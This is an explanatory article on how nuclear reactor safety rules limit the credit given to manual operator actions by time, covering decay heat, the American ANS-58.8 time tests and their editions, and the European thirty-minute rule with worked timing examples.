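# Time limits on credited operator actions in nuclear power plants

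## Why reactor safety rules divide actions by time

In an accident, a nuclear power plant relies partly on equipment that starts automatically and partly on operators who read instruments, follow procedures and work pumps and valves. Before a regulator licenses the plant, its owner must present a safety case, an analysis showing that fuel damage and radioactive release would stay within set limits in a defined list of accidents. Some of that analysis assumes that operators will take particular actions, such as opening a valve or switching a pump from one water supply to another. These are called credited actions. Regulators decide which actions an owner may credit based largely on how many minutes the operators would have.

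Minutes matter because a reactor goes on producing heat after it has shut down.

### Heat after shutdown

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium and plutonium nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction, so inserting them stops it within seconds. However, the fragments of nuclei that have already split are radioactive, and they keep releasing heat as they decay, which no control can stop. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted over the following days because the tsunami had knocked out the power for cooling them.

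The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation for this decay heat in 1948, and it still serves for quick estimates:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the heat t seconds after shutdown, P₀ is the reactor's full power, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The fragments consist of hundreds of isotopes with half-lives from fractions of a second to many years, so their combined heat falls much more slowly than that of any single short-lived isotope. The heat from fuel that split at one instant falls roughly as time to the power −1.2. Adding up this heat for every instant of the run gives the two terms in the bracket.

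If a reactor has run for 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, then thirty minutes after shutdown t is 1,800, the first term is 0.2233 and the second is 0.0292. Their difference, multiplied by 0.0622, is 0.0121, or 1.2% of full power. The table gives the same calculation for other times. The last two columns are for a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, a common size for a plant that delivers about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. They are based on the assumption that all the heat boils away water already at 100°C.

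| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat (megawatts) | Water boiled away (tonnes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.6% | 77 | 123 |
| 30 minutes | 1.2% | 36 | 58 |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 31 | 49 |
| 72 hours | 0.33% | 10 | 16 |

Between the first and last rows, the elapsed time grows by a factor of more than four thousand, while the heat falls by a factor of about eight. Most of that drop comes early. The remaining heat is modest and hardly falls from one hour to the next, but the water needed for cooling adds up, from about 37 tonnes in the first half hour to some 1,600 tonnes over three days. How long the reactor ran before shutdown also matters more as time passes. If the same reactor had run for only a month, its heat would be 1.1% of full power instead of 1.2% at 30 minutes, but 0.20% instead of 0.33% at 72 hours.

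American law has a separate design requirement for removing this heat. Criterion 34 of the General Design Criteria, an appendix to *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (1956) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a system that removes decay heat from the core fast enough to keep the fuel and the cooling circuit within their design limits.

### Seconds, minutes and days

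Different tasks in the same plant have very different deadlines. The reactor trip, the rapid insertion of the control rods, has the shortest. Until the rods go in, the core is still at or near full power, and it produces as much heat in one second at full power as decay heat produces in about 80 seconds half an hour after shutdown. If the coolant stops flowing or the power begins to climb, operators don't have time to read a gauge and discuss it, so instruments detect the departure from normal and logic circuits release the rods. Electricity for cooling can be nearly as urgent. Criterion 17 in the same appendix requires at least one of the plant's two connections to the grid to be available within a few seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break in the cooling circuit lets water out faster than the normal supply can replace it.

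After a large pipe break in a pressurised water reactor, operators or automatic controls must change the source of cooling water within minutes. Emergency pumps first inject water from a storage tank. The water runs out through the break and collects at the bottom of the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Before the tank runs dry, the valves must be realigned so that the pumps recirculate the collected water. *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file on a safety issue that its staff identified in 1978, records that some American plants of the time left this changeover to the operators, and that the time they had depended on the size of the break. For example, a tank of 1,200 cubic metres would last 20 minutes if the pumps drew one cubic metre a second, and more than three hours if they drew a tenth of that.

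Refilling a tank can wait for days if the plant already holds enough water to absorb the early decay heat. Some recent designs hold enough for 72 hours, which gives staff time to find a pump, a hose and more water. By then the reactor in the table boils off about 4.4 litres a second, which an ordinary fire pump can replace.

### The terms of a safety case

In the example of the changeover from tank to collected water, the pipe break is the initiating event, the failure or outside hazard that starts an accident sequence. The 2022 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many national regulators follow, lists equipment failures, operator errors and natural events among the possible causes of such events. Designers have to postulate these events in advance.

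A design-basis accident is one that the plant must be shown, on conservative assumptions, to withstand within set limits. For loss of coolant, the American criteria include a break equivalent to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, with water pouring from both ends. The emergency pumps, the tank and the valves belong to a safety system, which is equipment that shuts the reactor down, cools it or contains radioactivity in an accident. The safety system also includes the instruments and logic that start this equipment, which engineers call the protection system. When the protection system starts the pumps without a human command, the start is an automatic actuation.

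A conservative analysis uses unfavourable values for uncertain inputs. The analyst assumes that decay heat is at the high end of its range, that stored water is at the low end, and that one component fails when it is needed. A best-estimate analysis uses the most realistic values instead. The choice between them also affects assumptions about operators, because in a conservative analysis the analyst must be pessimistic about how soon an operator will work a valve as well as about the valve itself.

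Whether a manual changeover can be a credited action depends on two intervals. The time available runs from the operators' first indication that the action is needed to the last moment at which it still works. The time required is how long the operators need to detect the problem, diagnose it, and plan and complete the action. According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, engineers find the time available by modelling the fault and the plant's response to it. The time required comes from breaking the task into steps, from simulator runs or from watching people do the task.

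Suppose the tank would empty 20 minutes after the break, and a low-level alarm sounds at minute 12. If the valves take two minutes to travel, the operators must give the command by minute 18, so they have six minutes available. An analyst who ignored the valve travel would overstate that time by two minutes. A crew that needs four minutes has a margin of two, which has to cover a slow crew, a late alarm and any error in the model of the tank.

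A plant's grace period is the time after an event during which a safety function is assured without any action by staff. The IAEA gives a typical range of 20 minutes to 12 hours. Designers can provide it through automatic actuation, systems that work by gravity or natural circulation, or the bulk of the materials. For example, a heavy concrete containment takes a long time to warm up.

### What operators may do and what the analysis may assume

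A time limit on credited actions restricts what the safety case may assume, but it does not stop operators from acting sooner. Under ONR's guidance, operators should be able to start a safety system by hand if they recognise the need for it before the instruments detect it. If an automatic system fails on demand, nothing should stop them from trying to restore it immediately. However, the plant's owner may not ordinarily rely on either action to show that the plant survives a design-basis accident. Similarly, under IAEA guidance that ONR quotes, a conservative analysis gives operators no credit for diagnosing an event or starting to respond until a set time has passed. After that, the analyst may credit a correct action only by showing that the circumstances allow it, including the working conditions, the written procedures, the crew's training and the information available to them.

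Analysts therefore deliberately assume that operators respond more slowly than they usually would. If the calculated result is unacceptable without early operator action, the owner of a new design normally has to fix the problem with equipment, such as a larger tank or a valve that operates automatically, rather than by promising a faster crew.

The same operator action can be credited in one part of a safety case and not in another. Alongside the design-basis analysis, owners carry out a probabilistic analysis that estimates how often various accident sequences would damage the fuel. ONR wants best-estimate timings in the probabilistic analysis, so an operator action at ten minutes may legitimately lower the calculated risk while receiving no credit in the conservative design-basis analysis of the same accident.

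An operator action is credited if the safety case depends on it. The NRC uses the word in this sense when its review plan identifies operator actions credited in the safety analysis report, the American document that sets out the safety case, as actions that a change to the control room might affect. Operators may also take many useful actions that are not credited in any analysis.

### The basic allocation

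The international rule is in the IAEA's design requirements, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSR-2/1, 2016), in two paragraphs that ONR's guide reproduces. Paragraph 5.11 requires the design to actuate safety systems automatically when an initiating event calls for prompt and reliable action, so that the plant's condition does not get worse. Paragraph 5.12 lets designers rely on operators to start systems by hand or take other steps when prompt action is unnecessary, provided that the interval between detection and the required action is "sufficiently long" and the plant has adequate procedures for the task. It also requires an assessment of how an operator could make matters worse by operating the wrong equipment or misdiagnosing the fault.

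Reactor safety rules divide operator actions by time more because of concern about error than about speed. When NRC staff assessed in 1982 whether to require more automation, they assumed that automatic controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands. They assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. On those figures, operators are a hundred times as likely to fail as automatic controls early in an accident, but only ten times as likely later. The staff also assumed that operators carried out a tenth of the short-term emergency actions and half of the long-term ones, and that new rules would automate half of the operators' short-term actions but only a fifth of their long-term ones. These figures show the reasoning behind the division better than its size, because they were working assumptions and the staff called the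 uncertainties in the analysis very large.

American law addresses the matter through requirements on equipment. General Design Criterion 20 requires the protection system to do two things. First, it must automatically start the appropriate systems, including those that control the chain reaction, to keep the fuel within its design limits during anticipated operational occurrences, which are upsets that a plant should expect at least once in its life, such as a turbine trip or the loss of all power from the grid. Second, it must sense accident conditions and start the systems and components important to safety. The word "automatically" appears only in the first requirement, though a system of sensors and logic could hardly meet the second in any other way. Criterion 20 does not require every later step to be automatic. The plants in which operators switched the pumps' supply from the tank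 to the collected water also had automatic protection.

Both texts may change. The IAEA is drafting a revision of SSR-2/1 that will extend the requirements to reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, according to *DS562*, a page kept by the German reactor safety organisation GRS. In the United States, the NRC published a proposed rule on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting in July 2026 and plans to issue the final version in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In June 2026, Criterion 20 was still as described above.

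Criterion 20 and the two IAEA paragraphs do not specify a time in minutes. An owner who wants to credit a manual changeover could therefore argue that the six minutes available are "sufficiently long", and a regulator could disagree. American engineers responded with a standard that sets numerical time tests, while European regulators settled on a general figure of about thirty minutes.

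## The American standard's time tests for operator actions

Before American engineers had a standard, many designers assumed that operators would contribute nothing during the first ten minutes of an accident, which the industry called the ten-minute rule. In *Safety Related Operator Action*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory review for the NRC, Bott and Haas found no written statement of the rule and no recorded basis for it, and designers often used other figures. In 1973 a committee of the American Nuclear Society set out to replace the rule with a standard. The draft was numbered ANSI-N660, after the American National Standards Institute, which approves national standards, and it became ANSI/ANS-58.8 in 1984.

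The first draft applied the ten-minute rule to all accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, voted against it in April 1974. The commission wanted more automation and suggested margins as long as an hour. After a rewrite and several more rounds of objections, the society released a draft for trial use in November 1976. It set a margin of 10 minutes for the most common class of events and 20 minutes for the two rarer classes. By 1982 the draft's figures were 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

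The writing group acknowledged that it had no data to justify particular values. According to Bott and Haas, the group went ahead because designers needed a consistent basis and because regulators and owners were settling the same question again for each plant.

### From the design limit back to the alarm

The American Nuclear Society's draft, *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, covers only "required" actions, its term for credited actions in the analysis of design-basis accidents. It leaves out two other groups. Optional actions improve a safety system's performance, but the plant must be acceptable without them. Unplanned actions may help in unforeseen events. Bott and Haas found very few required actions in the safety analysis reports of the time. One followed the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets water from the reactor's cooling circuit leak into the steam circuit.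 Operators had to start cooling and depressurising the reactor nine minutes after it tripped on low pressure.

Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, describe how a designer applies the draft to such an action. The designer first works out the time available:

1. Find the time, counted from the start of the event, at which the accident would exceed a design limit if nobody acted.
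2. Subtract the equipment and process delay. A standby pump takes time to start, for example, and its water takes more time to bring a temperature down.
3. Subtract the delay between the start of the event and the first alarm.

Two tests then determine whether the remaining time is enough for an operator.

Under Time Test 1, any safety action needed during the first part of the response to an event must be automatic. The length of this period depends on the event's category, which other American standards define by frequency and severity. Category I is normal operation, so the test starts at category II.

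| Event category | Example | Time Test 1 in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| II: moderate frequency | Turbine trip | 5 minutes |
| III: infrequent | Failure of a main steam relief valve | 10 minutes |
| IV: limiting fault | Loss of coolant | 20 minutes |

The draft gives operators these minutes to recover from the initial stress, diagnose the event and plan what to do. They also check that the automatic systems have started, manually start any that haven't, and monitor whether the systems are working properly.

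Time Test 2 covers the action itself and has a fixed and a variable part. In the fixed part, operators notice a simple signal that the action is needed, such as an alarm or an indicator, and then diagnose and plan. In the 1982 draft, this part is one minute for category II events and longer for the other two categories. The variable part is at least 45 seconds for each manipulation, such as turning a switch, which includes checking a status light or meter to confirm that the equipment has responded.

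The designer may drop the fixed part if the action is the operators' first and Test 2 starts as soon as Test 1 ends, since the operators have just had several minutes to diagnose and plan. Later sequences must include the fixed part. For example, if a new alarm some time after a turbine trip calls for a second set of four manipulations, the designer must allow one minute plus 45 seconds for each manipulation, or four minutes in all.

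In symbols, an operator action passes if

M + F + 0.75n ≤ L − A − E

where all times are in minutes. M is the Test 1 period, F is the fixed part of Test 2 (zero for the first sequence) and n is the number of manipulations. L is the time at which the accident would exceed the limit, A is the time of the first alarm and E is the equipment and process delay.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a category IV accident would exceed a design limit 32 minutes after it begins. The first alarm sounds at 1 minute, and the equipment needs 3 minutes to take effect, so the time available is 32 − 1 − 3 = 28 minutes. Because this is the operators' first action, the fixed part of Test 2 does not apply.

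| Manipulations | Test 1 | Test 2 | Total | Result against 28 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 24.5 minutes | Passes with 3.5 minutes to spare |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes | Passes with 0.5 minutes to spare |
| 11 | 20 minutes | 8.25 minutes | 28.25 minutes | Fails by 0.25 minutes |

With six manipulations, the analyst assumes the operators start at minute 21 and finish halfway through minute 26. The equipment takes effect three minutes later, well before the limit. With eleven manipulations, it takes effect 15 seconds after the limit.

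The designer of the eleven-manipulation plant must either automate the action or change the plant so that the times fit within the limit. A small change would be enough, such as a valve that travels 15 seconds faster or a single switch that replaces two. A larger water tank might extend the limit.

Fifteen seconds is a very small margin for deciding the result when 20 of the minutes come from a figure that nobody derived from data. Any numerical test has a sharp cutoff, and the writing group accepted this for the sake of consistency. The test's heavy dependence on the event's category is a more serious concern. If the same accident were in category III, the eleven manipulations would need only 18.25 minutes and would pass with almost ten minutes to spare. Moving an event from category III to category IV adds as much to the required time as 13 extra manipulations.

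Test 1 in the draft is enough to settle the earlier argument about the manual changeover from tank to collected water, which operators had to command by minute 18. It rules out a manual changeover after a large break, because that is a category IV event, however quickly the crew can work the valves. By 1982 the NRC already required automatic changeover at newer plants.

### Why rarer accidents get more time

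The standard sets longer periods for categories III and IV on the assumption that severe accidents are more stressful and that operators are less familiar with rare ones. According to *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the final report of the Oak Ridge programme on operator actions by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, the writing group got the category III values by roughly interpolating between those of the other two categories.

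Bott and Haas had asked operators about both ideas in a written survey. Thirty operators of pressurised water reactors each picked, from a list of twenty events, the three most likely to cause stress and the three hardest to diagnose. Twenty-five chose loss of coolant as a likely cause of stress, and the main reason they gave was fear of the consequences. However, it was not among the three events they most often called hard to diagnose. Twenty operators chose a failed steam generator tube as hard to diagnose, more than chose any other event, mainly because its symptoms resemble those of other events. Few operators mentioned unfamiliarity as a reason for difficulty or stress.

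The survey therefore supports the idea about stress better than the idea about familiarity. Beare and colleagues explained that the familiarity idea is weak because operators know accidents mostly from training, which concentrates on the worst ones. Every operator knew the large loss-of-coolant accident well, although none had seen one at a working plant. The researchers also argued that the speed of diagnosis probably depends at least as much on what the control room displays, and how clearly, as on operators' familiarity with the event. In their simulator tests, operators' response times did not follow the categories. The researchers called the minutes in Test 1 and the fixed part of Test 2 arbitrary.

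On average, the surveyed operators estimated that after a loss of coolant they would take about two minutes to get over the shock, diagnose the event, plan and begin the first action. That is a tenth of the draft's Test 1 period. These estimates are opinions about an accident the operators had never faced, and a design value has to cover slow crews as well as average ones. However, a crew that took five times as long would still have half the period left.

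### Shock, checking, diagnosis, action

The tests also imply that operators respond in a certain order. After the alarm, they are briefly in shock and do nothing useful. They then check the automatic systems, work out which accident they are facing and find the procedure for it. Test 1 allows time for this thinking. The operators act only afterwards, making immediate corrections first and taking further steps later, under less stress. Test 2 allows time for these actions.

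Bott and Haas asked 43 operators about a version of this model. Thirty-seven accepted it as a reasonable general description, and two rejected it. Those two said that the shock was negligible and that diagnosis and immediate action happened almost simultaneously. Several operators who accepted the model made similar comments. In conversation, operators said they often respond to a symptom, such as a low water level or a high pressure, without waiting to learn what caused it. Some added that if an accident became serious enough, they would set the procedures aside and do whatever was necessary to get the control rods in and keep the core under water.

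According to Beare and colleagues, an earlier Oak Ridge study had concluded from operator interviews and plant records that the model was probably inaccurate for some events. Operators memorize certain immediate actions and perform them before opening the written procedure. They also use the plant's response to one action to help diagnose the problem, so diagnosis and action alternate. New emergency procedures were making this more common because they started from symptoms, whereas the older ones required operators to identify a named accident first.

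If operators act sooner than the model allows, the time tests require more time than necessary. But the tests can require too little time when operators alternate between diagnosis and action, for example because the first action doesn't have the expected effect and they have to think again. The draft puts nearly all the thinking time before the first manipulation. It allows one minute for a later sequence after a category II event, and nothing within a sequence beyond the 45 seconds for each step. One operator in the survey said that a second period of diagnosis may be necessary between the immediate and the later actions.

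Kozinsky and colleagues objected to using time as the only measure. They wrote that too little time may guarantee failure but that operators can still fail when they have enough. Beare and colleagues agreed, and thought the draft's most important provision was its requirement for readouts clear enough that the operator can see the need for an action "without significant diagnosis", which is unrelated to time.

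Beare and colleagues also considered having the designer compare the probability that an operator completes an action correctly in time with the probability that a machine does. This test would address the question more directly, but they judged that the data and the models of human behaviour were too poor to support it in a design standard. Designers could at least calculate the times. The NRC staff's 1982 assessment, which assumed failure rates for people and automatic controls, was a crude attempt at such a comparison.

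### One error in one manipulation

Both time tests assume that the operators take the correct actions. Under a separate rule, a single operator error in one manipulation must not take the plant beyond its design requirements.

The rule extends the single-failure criterion in the NRC's regulations, under which a safety system must still do its job after any one of its components fails. For systems that carry water and other fluids, a companion standard from 1981, ANSI/ANS-58.9, requires the designer to treat an operator error as a potential single active failure, just like a pump that doesn't start. *Single Failures and Nuclear Operator Training* (Lochbaum, 2014) quotes the standard's definition of an operator error as "a single incorrect or omitted action" by someone attempting a safety-related manipulation.

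In the example with six manipulations, the designer would suppose, for each one in turn, that the operator skips it or gets it wrong. If the fourth manipulation opens the only valve through which cooling water can reach the core, the design fails even though it passed both time tests. The designer could add a second valve on a parallel pipe, with its own switch.

One limit of the rule came up at a nuclear waste treatment plant, where auditors wanted to count a hand-operated valve on a shared air line as a potential single failure because someone might leave it closed after maintenance. The plant's contractor disagreed, citing the definitions of operator error in both standards. The American Nuclear Society replied in *ANS Issues Clarification on ANSI/ANS-58.9-1981* (Nuclear News, 2009) that the designer need not count the valve if it can be physically locked in position and the design documents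 require it to be locked open.

Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that protection against a single error is too little. He pointed out that candidates for operator licences had averaged no more than 90% in their examinations over the previous decade and needed only 80% to pass. Examination marks are weak evidence for this, because colleagues and written procedures can catch an operator's mistake in the control room. A better argument for his conclusion is that a crew that misidentifies the accident can make several wrong manipulations for the same reason, and the definition covers only one. Bott and Haas noted a related gap in the draft standard, which did not address wrong actions that operators cannot reverse.

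### The editions of 1984, 1994 and 2019

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), the first full edition, kept the time tests as a condition for crediting an operator action. If an action failed them, the alternatives were still an automatic system or a redesign.

Within a few years the society's working group was checking the tests against newer data. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a 1991 conference paper from General Electric, describes the aim as finding out whether the data supported the tests or whether the times, or even the philosophy behind them, had to change. Spurgin (1992) reanalysed simulator records from both main types of American reactor for the same purpose. The NRC hoped to use the revised standard to resolve its open issue on operator actions, but eventually closed the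 issue without new requirements.

The second edition came out in 1994. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014), a paper by engineers at the Korean design company KEPCO E&C, gives the edition's figures. The 5, 10 and 20 minutes from the 1982 draft remain, now as minimum times for diagnosis, but the time for the action is different.

| Event category | Diagnosis, 1982 draft and 1994 edition | Action, 1982 draft (first sequence) | Action, 1994 edition |
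|---|---|---|---|
| II | 5 minutes | 0.75n minutes | 1 + n minutes |
| III | 10 minutes | 0.75n minutes | 3 + n minutes |
| IV | 20 minutes | 0.75n minutes | 5 + n minutes |

As before, n is the number of manipulations. Each now takes a full minute, and Lee and colleagues include the fixed part even for a single first action. The shortest possible manual response therefore takes 7 minutes in category II, 14 in category III and 26 in category IV. In the worked example, six manipulations in category IV now need 20 + 5 + 6 = 31 minutes, so an action that passed the draft's test with 3.5 minutes to spare fails by 3 minutes. The largest number of manipulations that fits into 28 minutes falls from ten to three.

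The 1994 edition also addresses some of the criticism of the behavioural model. Its sequence of events includes the moment when the crew reaches the procedure step that triggers the action, and the time for the action runs from that moment. This suits symptom-based procedures, in which a crew works through a series of checks before reaching the relevant instruction.

An event's category still greatly affects the minimum time. Lee and colleagues give the example of a break in the letdown line, which carries water out of the reactor's cooling circuit. This break is classed as an event of moderate frequency at Korean plants, but as infrequent in System 80, the American design on which they are based. A single manipulation would therefore need at least 7 minutes at the Korean plants and 14 at a System 80 plant. For licensing, the Korean analyses instead assumed no operator action for 30 minutes,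 and the NRC accepted credit for operator action after 10 minutes for System 80, four minutes earlier than the 1994 figures would have allowed.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) sets the minimum times that a design must provide before the safety analysis may credit an operator action. These times apply only to design-basis events that cause an automatic reactor trip, and owners are not meant to use them as actual action times in procedures or training. This edition has separate times for local actions, which operators carry out at the equipment, outside the main control room. It also has an exception that allows decisions to be based on performance data instead of the general times.

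The third edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), relies mainly on data from the individual plant. It dropped the word "design" from the title. Its scope statement covers criteria and methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the time requirements of "time-limited manual actions", and does not mention minimum intervals. These actions can come from design-basis events or from the plant's licensing basis, the set of commitments and analyses on which the regulator granted its licence. The society reaffirmed the edition in October 2024.

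The older time tests suited designers who needed to know early whether to pay for an automatic system, before they had a finished control room, procedures or crew to observe. An operating plant has all three, and its times can change. If the owner replaces a motor-driven valve with one that takes a minute longer to open, operators have a minute less for every action that depends on the valve, even though their task looks the same. An owner who tracks these times can find the affected actions and check again that crews can finish them in time.

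## The thirty-minute rule in Europe and international standards

The American standard gave operators 5, 10 or 20 minutes to diagnose an event, depending on its category. European regulators instead expect the plant to stay within its limits for about thirty minutes without operator action in any design-basis accident. The main texts share that figure but differ on when the period starts, which facilities the rule covers and how an owner may depart from it.

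### The rule in four texts

Germany had the rule in a published standard by 1985. It appears in section 4.5.3 of *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), better known as KTA 3501. KTA is the committee that writes German nuclear safety standards, and this one covers the instruments and logic that start safety systems. Under that section, these should start protective actions automatically, and designers may let operators start, interrupt or reset such actions only in justified exceptional cases. If operators have to start something by hand to control an accident, the design must ensure that they don't have to do it in the first 30 minutes.

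The standard has a special class of alarm for these later actions, class S, which requires the operators to start a protective action within a set period. The other two classes only indicate a fault in the safety system or in the ordinary operating systems. A missing class S alarm could prevent a manual action, just as a failed sensor can prevent an automatic one. The standard covers the testing of these alarms along with testing of the protection system.

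A note to section 4.5.3 allows justified exceptions for very rare events, such as an outside impact on the plant during refuelling. The American time tests, by contrast, required more minutes for rarer accidents. The German note gives no reason for the exceptions, but cost is a likely one, since an automatic system adds little safety if it protects against an event that can only happen in a few weeks of the year and probably never will.

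KTA reviewed the 1985 text in 1990, 1995 and 2000 and left it unchanged each time. The current edition is *Reactor protection system and surveillance devices of the safety system* (2015), although Germany shut down its last power reactors in April 2023.

Britain's version is in the Safety Assessment Principles, the benchmarks ONR's inspectors use to judge a safety case. Under Principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically in response to fast-acting faults, which ONR describes as "typically less than 30 minutes", and then do their job without human intervention. Principle ESS.9 covers accidents in which operators eventually have to help. The owner must show that the safety system can run unaided for long enough, which a supporting paragraph puts at approximately 30 minutes. An emergency pump that starts by itself but empties its tank in 15 minutes would start acceptably but not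 run long enough.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) publishes common requirements, called reference levels, for reactors in its members' countries. Level E9.3 in WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021) requires automatic or passive safety functions, so that no operator action is necessary within 30 minutes of the initiating event. The owner must justify any earlier action that the design requires. According to a footnote, such an action also needs clear written procedures, which crews must practise regularly in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of the control room. The same document requires at least five days of simulator training a year.

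The IAEA text is the weakest of the four. Its guide SSG-2, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, recommends that analysts credit no operator action until after "a conservatively specified time", which the owner should justify and validate for the particular reactor design. The guide gives 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 minutes for local actions in the field only as an example of what the minimum "may be". ONR describes the guide as requiring a minimum of 30 minutes, which is stronger than the guide's wording. A country could justify a different figure and still follow SSG-2.

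| Text | Minutes | Clock starts at | Scope | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTA 3501, 1985 edition | 30 | Not specified | Protective actions at nuclear power plants | Justified cases for very rare events |
| ONR, ESS.8 and ESS.9 | About 30, plus communication, travel and work for local actions | Indication to the operator | Design-basis faults at all nuclear facilities | Case by case at existing plants; some simple tasks |
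| WENRA, level E9.3 | 30 | Initiating event | Existing reactors | Justified actions with procedures and simulator practice |
| IAEA, SSG-2 | 30 in the control room, 60 in the field, as an example | Not specified | Conservative analysis of nuclear power plants | Owner justifies the time for each design |

Practice varies more outside Europe. For the letdown-line break, the delay before operator action was 30 minutes in the Korean analyses and 10 minutes in the American one.

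The companies that buy reactors also consider how much time operators have to act, but for a different purpose. EUR (2020), a group of electricity companies that includes EDF of France and Fortum of Finland, publishes requirements for new light-water reactors in Europe. One requirement covers complex sequences, which are accidents beyond the design basis, such as a fairly common upset combined with the failure of every duplicate of a safety system. There are too many for a designer to address each one, so the designer selects among them by weighing four factors: the event's frequency, its consequences, how close the plant is to a sudden worsening, and the grace period for necessary human actions. If the other factors are equal, a sequence that leaves operators ten minutes is therefore a stronger candidate for dedicated equipment than one that leaves them ten hours.

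The start of the clock makes little difference after a large pipe break, because alarms sound almost at once, but it matters for a slow leak. Suppose the first clear indication comes eight minutes after the leak begins. Under WENRA's wording, operators may have to act from minute 30, when they have known about the problem for only 22 minutes. Under ONR's, they have the full half hour, until minute 38. In the British paragraph itself, the time runs from the start of the safety system, but ONR's guide instructs inspectors to count from when the operator learns of the demand. Counting from then is better if the purpose is to give people time to think, since nobody can diagnose a fault before there is some sign of it. It also gives designers a reason to provide earlier alarms, because they may then credit operator actions sooner.

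### From T0 to T4

ONR sets out the British calculation as a timeline with seven points:

- **T0:** the plant needs the safety system to operate.
- **T1:** the operator receives an indication of this need, and the 30-minute clock starts.
- **Tp:** on the analyst's estimate, the operators have detected the event, diagnosed it and are ready to act.
- **T2:** the analyst may begin to credit manual action.
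- **Tc:** the operators finish the action.
- **T3:** the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition.
- **T4:** the plant is in a safe, stable state.

Engineers may calculate, estimate or measure T1 and T3 from the behaviour of the plant and its instruments, but should choose conservative values. Human-factors specialists estimate Tp, also conservatively. Their estimate must include an orientation period in which operators finish or drop what they were doing, work through possibly many alarms and make sense of the situation.

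T2 is 30 minutes after T1, or Tp if that is later. With all times in minutes from T1, the test is

T2 = max(30, Tp)

Tc = T2 + task time

Tc < T3

The 30 minutes are therefore a minimum, and the analyst must use a longer time if a difficult diagnosis takes longer. The American time tests had fixed minutes for diagnosis in each category and made no provision for a fault that is unusually hard to recognise. In the British test, the owner estimates the time for the whole task rather than using a fixed allowance for each switch or valve.

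In a hypothetical accident, the last moment at which operator action would be effective, T3, is 44 minutes after the indication. The table compares three possible responses. The local action takes 18 minutes for communication, travel and work at the equipment.

| | Control-room action, easy diagnosis | Control-room action, hard diagnosis | Local action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators ready (Tp) | 18 | 34 | 18 |
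| Credit starts (T2) | 30 | 34 | 30 |
| Task time | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Action complete (Tc) | 36 | 40 | 48 |
| Result against T3 = 44 | Passes by 8 minutes | Passes by 4 minutes | Fails by 4 minutes |

The delays that the first two responses can absorb differ by more than the four minutes in the last row. In the first, diagnosis could take 12 minutes longer than the analyst expects without changing the result, because the operators would still be ready when credit starts. It could take almost 20 minutes longer before the action failed. In the second, a four-minute delay uses up the whole margin. ONR recommends that owners test whether a small delay would turn a pass into a serious failure.

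The local action fails because of the rule. The analyst estimates that the operators would be ready at minute 18 and finish at minute 36, eight minutes before the limit, but the owner still can't credit the action in the design-basis analysis. One solution is to put a motor on the valve and a switch in the control room, which might reduce the task from 18 minutes to 6. Another is to delay T3. If T3 depends on a tank that the pumps drain at 0.4 cubic metres a second, a five-minute delay requires another 120 cubic metres of water, and the local action would then pass by one minute.

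It would still fail under the 60 minutes in the IAEA example. ONR sets no fixed time for local actions. If the control room directs the work, the analyst allows at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis there, then adds the time for each remaining step. The total can be stricter or more lenient than a fixed hour. If a field operator needs 35 minutes to get the message and reach the equipment through a damaged building, work cannot begin before minute 65. ONR therefore accepts 60 minutes as a possible assumption early in a design but warns that it may be too short even as a best estimate.

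### The clock starts only once

Accidents often produce new information after the first half hour, such as a second pump failing or a tank reaching its low-level alarm. ONR does not require another 30-minute wait each time. The rule is meant to give operators time to make sense of an unexpected event, and they do most of this at the beginning. The owner only has to show that there is enough time for each later task.

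Suppose that in the invented accident a new alarm sounds at minute 50, and the crew needs nine minutes to decide what to do and six to do it. The analyst can credit the second action as complete at minute 65. If the thirty-minute clock restarted with each new alarm, the analyst could not credit the crew with starting the action until minute 80 or finishing it until minute 86. With several alarms in an hour, the clock might never run out, and the safety case would have to assume that the crew took no action for hours. Designers would have to automate nearly every long-term task to meet such a rule, even though the time pressure that justified automation would have passed by then.

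The second event may be harder to understand than the first. A crew that has settled on the wrong diagnosis can take longer to abandon it than it would have taken to make a fresh one. The American draft allowed as little as one minute for this second diagnosis. British owners have no fixed figure and must estimate the time for the particular task, so the protection depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

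### Best estimates in other analyses

The thirty-minute rule applies to the conservative analysis of design-basis accidents. In other parts of the safety case, deliberately assuming a slow crew would give incorrect results.

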